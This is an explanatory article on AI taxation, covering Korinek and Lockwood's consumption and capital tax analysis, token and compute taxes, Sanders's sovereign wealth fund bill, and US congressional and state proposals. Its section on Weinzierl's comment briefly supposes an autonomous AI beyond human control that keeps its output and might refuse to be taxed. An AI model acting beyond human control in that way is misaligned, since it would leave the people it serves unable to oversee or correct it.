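A corporate tax falls only on rents if firms can deduct investment immediately but cannot deduct interest. US law allows both deductions. Korinek and Lockwood's theory therefore suggests removing the interest deduction, whereas Acemoglu would slow the deduction for investment.

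### When AI systems keep what they produce

In the second stage a consumption tax fails too, because little of what AI systems produce reaches people. The systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything in data centers, power plants and more AI. Korinek and Lockwood model this as a single AI entity that owns all capital. In their model, the government takes a fixed share of that capital each year, including the year's growth, and gives it to people to spend. They call this a harvesting problem, since taking more today leaves less to grow.

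If people value consumption next year at 96 percent of consumption now, the best tax rate is 4 percent a year. If AI capital worth 100 grows to 120 in a year, the government takes 4 percent of the 120, or 4.8, which is 24 percent of the year's gain. This works more like a wealth tax, though Korinek and Lockwood call it a capital income tax.

The 4 percent rate in the paper's introduction is a poor guide to how much a government should take, because it depends on a convenient assumption about preferences. Fast growth gives people a reason to take more now, because they will be richer later, and a reason to wait, because whatever they leave will grow. The assumption makes these reasons cancel out, but Korinek and Lockwood think it more realistic that the first is stronger. In their example, with the same 20 percent growth, the best rate is then about 11 percent, or almost two-thirds of the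 year's gain.

Some countries could face a version of this problem long before any AI is autonomous. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that inequality within a country is the same whether the gains go to foreign owners or to an autonomous AI. A country that imports its AI can tax the services its residents buy, but it will struggle to tax profits that the provider reinvests in its own country. Developing economies would then lose revenue from this as well as from the loss of labor-intensive industries that Korinek had warned about.

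### Verdicts on specific proposals

Korinek and Lockwood judge each proposed AI tax by whether it falls on consumption or on the equipment that firms use to produce. Robot taxes fall on equipment, as do compute taxes, which apply to the chips or computing operations used to train or run AI. In the first stage, both discourage investment, so Korinek and Lockwood would use them only if consumption taxes can't raise enough revenue. In their Brookings article, they liken a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. In the second stage, when AI systems control the chips and robots, both taxes become ways to tax those systems.

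A token tax is a charge on the units of text or data that an AI model processes. The provider collects it when selling use of the model. Korinek and Lockwood support this tax in the first stage if only consumers pay it. A family would pay it on a chatbot subscription, but a hospital would not pay it on AI used to treat patients. Value-added tax (VAT), which businesses can reclaim on their supplies, already works this way. Korinek and Lockwood take the same view of taxes on digital services and on services that robots provide, such as home cleaning. Taxes designed like this would do little to slow job losses, because a firm that replaces its staff with AI would be exempt.

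The paper's model covers only how to raise revenue. Korinek has argued elsewhere, with Stiglitz, that taxes on robots can steer companies toward technology that makes workers more productive, and that this is worth some lost output when redistribution is costly. Steering stops working once labor has lost most of its value. His objection to robot taxes is narrower than the Brookings article suggests, and it is compatible with a temporary automation tax like the one in the IMF note's simulation.

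Korinek and Lockwood are more positive about public ownership. A sovereign wealth fund could buy shares in AI companies before wages shrink. Such a fund is owned by the state, and its returns can pay for public services or dividends to citizens. They see this as insurance. If AI disappoints, the fund earns little but wage taxes keep coming in. If AI replaces labor, the fund's gains replace some of the lost wage taxes. Unlike a tax on the normal return, buying shares at market prices doesn't discourage investment, though the government must first raise the money.

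Korinek and Lockwood also recommend windfall clauses, which are voluntary commitments by AI companies to share exceptional profits widely. Anthropic has since made a similar pledge, committing some of its shares to a public benefit fund. But a government can't plan its budget around such commitments, because companies are free not to make them.

### Weinzierl's comment

Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School reviewed an earlier draft in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025). He doubted that moving to consumption taxes would be a big change, because most rich countries already have VAT and US tax breaks for saving make the income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households. Korinek and Lockwood accepted the point and thanked him for it in the final paper.

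Weinzierl would put displaced workers first. Equal payments are the only means of redistribution in the model, so it leads to a universal basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone. He suspects that such a payment would do little to help societies adjust, and suggests subsidizing work that people find meaningful even if the market pays nothing for it. A footnote in the final paper cites research by Korinek and Juelfs, who found that tying payments to work is worthwhile only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as social ties, political stability or the structure it gives to daily life. People who already value the meaning in their work would do it without a subsidy.

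Weinzierl thinks the standard theory of capital taxation misses one purpose of taxing dividends, interest and profits, which is to help people accept the economic system as legitimate. If the owners of AI become vastly richer, he expects this benefit to matter more than the investment lost to the taxes, especially in a world of plenty. He doesn't estimate the benefit's size, but it may explain why most countries tax capital income even though under the standard theory they shouldn't.

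He also asked why an AI beyond human control would let people tax it. The final paper offers other readings of its model, in which either a few satiated owners hold the capital or a government or nonprofit runs the AI. People could still collect taxes in those cases, but Korinek and Lockwood have no answer for an AI that nobody controls.

### Trammell and Patel's case for taxing capital

Philip Trammell, a Stanford economist who had also commented on Korinek and Lockwood's paper, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a different conclusion in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They start from Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth concentrates over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. As long as machines needed workers, more capital meant lower returns and higher wages, much as a third hammer is of little use to someone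 with two hands. If machines can run without workers, returns no longer fall in this way, and nearly all income ends up with the owners of capital.

Ownership is already far more unequal than income. The US Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well over 0.9 for holdings of listed shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, which gains little from automation, and small savers can't buy into most private AI companies. Trammell and Patel concluded that a global tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich, was essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

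They qualified this in a note added to the essay on January 3, 2026, conceding that in an economy without labor, a flat consumption tax with equal payments causes no inefficiency. They still object that the tax does not stop ownership from concentrating. Everyone could live well while a handful of people owned all productive capital and held the power that comes with it. Korinek and Lockwood judge taxes by what people can consume, and by that standard their tax is better. But their model gives no weight to who owns the capital, so it can't be used to decide whether spreading ownership is worth a loss of growth.

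Trammell and Patel expect that loss to be larger than it would be today, because an automated economy grows by adding capital. They also expect capital to escape national taxes more easily. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much of the capital as the other after about a decade at a 5 percent return. At a 100 percent return, this takes a year. They also don't think governments could rely on taxing land and other natural resources, which earn only about 5 percent of world income. This weakens one part of Korinek and Lockwood's plan, but not their case for taxing monopoly profits.

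The economist Brian Albrecht replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He finds it plausible that labor's share will fall a long way but doubts that it will reach zero. Unless machines become perfect substitutes for people, that would require capital to keep earning enough to attract new saving, however much capital already existed. This is harder because AI hardware quickly becomes obsolete. If it loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, every additional machine must always earn at least 33 percent a year.

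Albrecht argues that workers bear much of a capital tax as long as wages still matter. If savers require a fixed return after tax, the tax leaves fewer investments worth making, so the economy builds less capital and wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still save less and spend more. This effect is stronger when capital can multiply more easily, so the feature that leads Trammell and Patel to expect runaway inequality also undermines their remedy.

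How strong this reply is depends on how firmly savers insist on a fixed return. Acemoglu and Zwick were divided over US capital taxes by the same uncertainty. The reply also weakens as wages shrink, because people who earn almost nothing have little to lose from lower wages. For that case, Albrecht relays the economist Basil Halperin's point that governments could still tax consumption or land, which is close to what Korinek and Lockwood recommend.

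Growiec and colleagues, who surveyed the proposals in September 2026, took a position closer to Trammell and Patel's. They expect computing hardware and robots to become the scarcest input once AI can do all the thinking, so that income flows to whoever owns them. They favor either a basic income funded by capital taxes or universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in productive assets. Their framework deliberately leaves out how people decide what to save, so it shows which policies reduce inequality but not how much they reduce growth, which is Korinek and Lockwood's main concern. Korinek and Lockwood also list universal basic capital among the steps to take before labor loses its value.

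## Taxes on tokens and computing power, and public funds that own AI shares

Korinek and Lockwood accept a token tax as long as only consumers pay it. In *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a way to collect one. The company that sells an AI service would owe the government a percentage of each customer's bill. Sales to other businesses would be exempt, and so would AI companies with revenue below a threshold. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that charges $1 for tokens owes 10 cents. If it passes on the whole tax, the customer pays $1.10. If competition holds the price at $1, the company keeps 90 cents. Irwin and colleagues leave the question of which is more likely to further research with economists.

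### Collecting a token tax

A company could lower its tax by reporting fewer tokens than it sold. Irwin and colleagues would therefore require cloud companies, whose servers run the models, to check the reported number against their own records. If that fails, the tax authority would charge for the average number of tokens that this type of model uses. As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect how the model generated its text.

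Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only the last stage would work today. That stage requires AI companies to open their systems to outsiders. The same sentence can break into tokens in several valid ways, and many models also produce hidden reasoning that adds to the count. Some cloud companies, such as Google, also sell their own AI models. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to them, so these companies would audit themselves.

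Much of this is unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the bill. The tax authority then needs to know what customers paid, as it does for any sales tax. Token counts matter mainly for a fixed charge per token, which takes up a larger share of the price as AI gets cheaper. A charge of 10 cents is a 10 percent tax on tokens priced at $1, but a 50 percent tax once the price falls to 20 cents.

A token tax largely avoids the IMF note's objection about relocation. Companies owe the tax where the customer is, so they gain nothing by moving servers or profits abroad, and countries that import their AI also collect revenue. The main obstacle is political, as the United States threatened tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries introduce a token tax in regional groups, which would be harder to pressure.

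The definition problem is smaller because nobody has to decide whether a program replaces an accountant or helps her, but someone must still decide what counts as a consumer's purchase of AI. A person who asks a chatbot about her tax return pays the tax. If she instead buys tax software that sends her questions to the same model, the software company buys the tokens and is exempt as a business. Sellers could therefore avoid the tax by building AI into other products. VAT doesn't have this gap, because it applies to whatever the consumer finally buys.

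The exemption for businesses also addresses most of the IMF's concern about productivity. But Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to narrow the gap between taxes on automated and human work, and it can't do that if employers don't pay it. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* describes a similar conflict in AI taxes generally, which probably can't both raise a lot of money and sharply reduce the use of AI.

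The tax also misses open-weight models that users run themselves. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run one, so there is no seller and no bill. Irwin and colleagues worry that companies could switch to such models to escape the tax, and suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. But their rule already exempts companies that use AI for internal work, so this gap matters far more if the tax also covers business use.

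### Taxing computing power instead

A compute tax would cover self-hosted models, because even a company that runs its own AI has to buy or rent chips. Irwin and colleagues think it may be easier to audit than a token tax. Their main objection is that it doesn't track the value of what AI produces. If engineers halve the number of operations a model needs to write a website's code, the compute tax on that website also halves, although the code replaces as much human work as before. They argue that the token tax would stay the same because the code is the same length, but this is true only of a fixed charge per token. Revenue from their own percentage tax would also fall if the provider passed its savings on to customers.

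Korinek and Lockwood oppose a compute tax for now because it also falls on firms that use AI to produce things. The Tax Policy Center points out that a tax on training also discourages the work that makes models better. Companies could avoid the tax by training their models in another country and selling access at home.

Over a longer period, the compute tax is better at reducing income inequality. Growiec and colleagues assume the government distributes the revenue from either tax equally to everyone. At first, a token tax may reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because a few companies own most AI software, while ownership of other capital is somewhat less concentrated. They expect this effect to fade as income shifts from software to the scarcer hardware, while a tax on capital, including computing hardware, continues to reduce inequality.

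This result depends on software and hardware earning separate incomes. In practice, the price of a token also covers the provider's chips and electricity, so a tax on that price falls partly on hardware. Such a tax would probably fade more slowly than Growiec and colleagues predict, at least while people buy AI services directly.

They also discuss a proposal from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, for governments to cap the production of chips and robots and auction permits to build them. This would affect incomes much like a compute tax combined with equal payments to everyone. Companies would find the permits harder to evade than the tax, because they would have to buy them before building anything.

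### Taxes that companies pay in shares

Universal basic capital, the other policy that Growiec and colleagues favor, spreads ownership itself. They add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate the stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again. A state fund that holds shares for everyone can meet this condition.

The legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz have proposed creating public ownership of AI companies through a tax paid in shares. In *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, an article for the LPE Project, they say the tax would raise revenue and give the public a voice inside the largest AI firms. They credit Senator Bernie Sanders with putting the idea into practice by introducing the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026.

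Sanders's bill applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. Its legal definition covers businesses related to AI data centers, chips and other AI equipment, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. That is much wider than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the only targets Fortune named. A company that also does other business would have 90 days after the bill became law to separate its AI business, and the tax would then fall only on the AI part.

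The company would pay by issuing new shares until the government owned half of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund. It would keep its cash, but each existing owner's stake would halve. Any company that paid too little would owe enough extra shares to bring the government's holding to 60 percent.

A profits tax raises money only from profitable companies, and Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't yet profitable. A tax paid in shares, by contrast, immediately gives the government a claim on their future profits, as well as shareholder votes. Korinek and Lockwood's sovereign wealth fund would also get votes, but it would buy its shares at market prices.

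Sanders's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion. The bill would allow Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, on direct payments and services such as health care and housing. That is about $350 billion a year, or just over $1,000 per person.

The source of the cash is less clear. Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, so it would depend largely on dividends. Because the fund would own half the shares, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year for it to receive $350 billion, and companies that make losses can't contribute to that.

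The press release also claims that the companies would bear any loss in their value and the government would not. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it couldn't lose invested money. But it would own half of each company, so the fund and the payments to the public would shrink if share prices fell.

### Objections to a public stake

Valuation is less of a problem for this tax than for a wealth tax, because the tax takes half of the shares whatever they are worth. It becomes a problem when the fund pays out, because the Treasury would value unlisted companies by their most recent share sale, an appraisal or another reasonable method. A high price in one small sale could therefore raise the annual payout without bringing the fund any cash. The government would also have to measure each company's AI receipts to decide who owes the tax, so the IMF's definition problem applies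 here too.

The effect on investment is more serious. The tax, which Sanders calls "one-time", would also apply to every start-up that later passed $200 million in AI receipts. Investors deciding whether to fund a start-up would expect to lose half their stake if it succeeded.

Even companies that had already given the fund shares would owe it more whenever they issued new ones. Suppose such a company sells $100 million of new shares to build a data center and must give the fund an equal number for free. The existing private owners would break even only if the data center were worth $200 million. If the company used its own profits or a loan instead, $100 million would be enough. Young AI companies would suffer most, because they have few profits and raise much of their money by selling shares. The rule also covers shares given to employees.

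A profits tax with full expensing doesn't have this effect, because the government shares the cost of a company's investment by giving up revenue when the company invests. Sanders could remove much of the problem by exempting shares that companies sell to raise money, though companies could then use those sales to dilute the fund's stake.

Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. But under the bill, a US company that moved its legal home abroad would still count as American for tax purposes if its former shareholders kept more than half of the new company, unless it did substantial business in its new home country. This rule would not apply to companies founded abroad.

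A seven-member commission would manage the fund and use the government's votes to appoint as many directors as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety, competition or the environment ahead of the company's financial interests. Supporters see this as a main attraction of the bill, since a profits tax gives the public no say in how companies develop AI.

Sanders included safeguards against political interference. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, the president could remove them only for misconduct or failure to do their job, and the commission would publish its votes. But the president would choose all the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, so a party that controlled both chambers would control every list. A public that received annual payments from AI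 companies might also become less willing to accept safety rules that reduced those payments.

### Proposals in Congress and the states

Ramzanali lists 34 options for taxing AI. Ten fall on data centers, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, and four on employers that automate. The other five are general reforms, including the higher taxes on corporate income and capital gains that the IMF note prefers. Ramzanali doesn't recommend one option over the others, though he supports the House token-tax bill and appears in its sponsors' press release.

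He also argues that governments now subsidize AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, according to the figures he cites. Not all of these breaks are related to AI, but their size suggests that Congress could raise considerable revenue by cutting them, without having to define AI. This fits the IMF note's advice to reconsider existing tax breaks.

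Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the token-tax bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), on August 6, and the House referred it to two committees. Large AI companies would owe either 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliates, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would rise with unemployment once it exceeds 5 percent. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, the measure of unemployment includes people who have given up looking for work.

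For most sales, this would be a revenue tax. A company that sells $1 billion of AI services would owe $30 million under the revenue formula. It would owe more under the token formula only if its tokens were worth more than $1.5 billion, which could happen if it gave many of them away.

Unlike Irwin and colleagues, the sponsors would tax AI that businesses buy, partly to discourage them from replacing workers. The starting rate of 3 percent would have little effect on such decisions. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, a firm replaces a $50,000 worker with AI that costs $15,000, and the tax would add at most $450.

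The bill's stronger feature is that its tax rate rises with unemployment. The revenue would pay for a Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The rate would stay low if AI destroyed few jobs, and the program would grow if it destroyed many. This resembles the temporary tax in the IMF note's simulation, but the trigger is imprecise because a recession unrelated to AI would also raise the rate.

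The bill would also tax companies that run open-weight models themselves if they use the models to reduce workforce costs, according to Casar's press release, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). A tax inspector would have to determine whether a model had replaced staff or helped them, a distinction the IMF note considered too hard to write into law.

Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill to create an AI Horizon Fund on September 24. The largest technology companies would pay new taxes on AI and digital advertising, which would fund worker programs and higher unemployment benefits, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax based partly on the energy that data centers use, and for investing the proceeds in workers. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed changing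 how data centers are taxed and adding an excise tax, partly to help displaced workers.

States have moved faster on electricity. Virginia lawmakers approved a tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use, apparently the first in the US, according to Faivre and Cen. Electricity use is easy to measure because utilities already meter it, but power used for AI is hard to separate from power used for other computing. Companies can also avoid such a tax by building in another state. Ohio and Utah have moved to limit or attach conditions to their incentives for data centers. Ohio's utility regulator also requires large data centers to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. This requirement addresses the cost to other electricity customers more directly than a tax does.

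### What AI companies have proposed

Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a token tax. It describes most AI tax proposals as short on detail. Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, has proposed an American Equity Fund to distribute gains from owning AI, and OpenAI revived the idea in a recent policy paper. In his bill, Sanders cites OpenAI's support for a public wealth fund and Anthropic's support for a sovereign wealth fund.

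That isn't support for the bill itself, which goes much further than anything the AI companies or the White House had suggested, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026). When Fortune asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the proposed taxes or public ownership, neither answered. Their general statements don't specify the rate, who would pay or how much control the public would get, and these are the terms that would cost them money.

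Bills that the current Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Faivre and Cen point out that taxes have an advantage over most other AI legislation because the Senate can pass them by simple majority through budget reconciliation. That procedure is meant for measures that affect the budget, so it might not cover the forced breakups in Sanders's bill. The president could also veto any of these taxes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.
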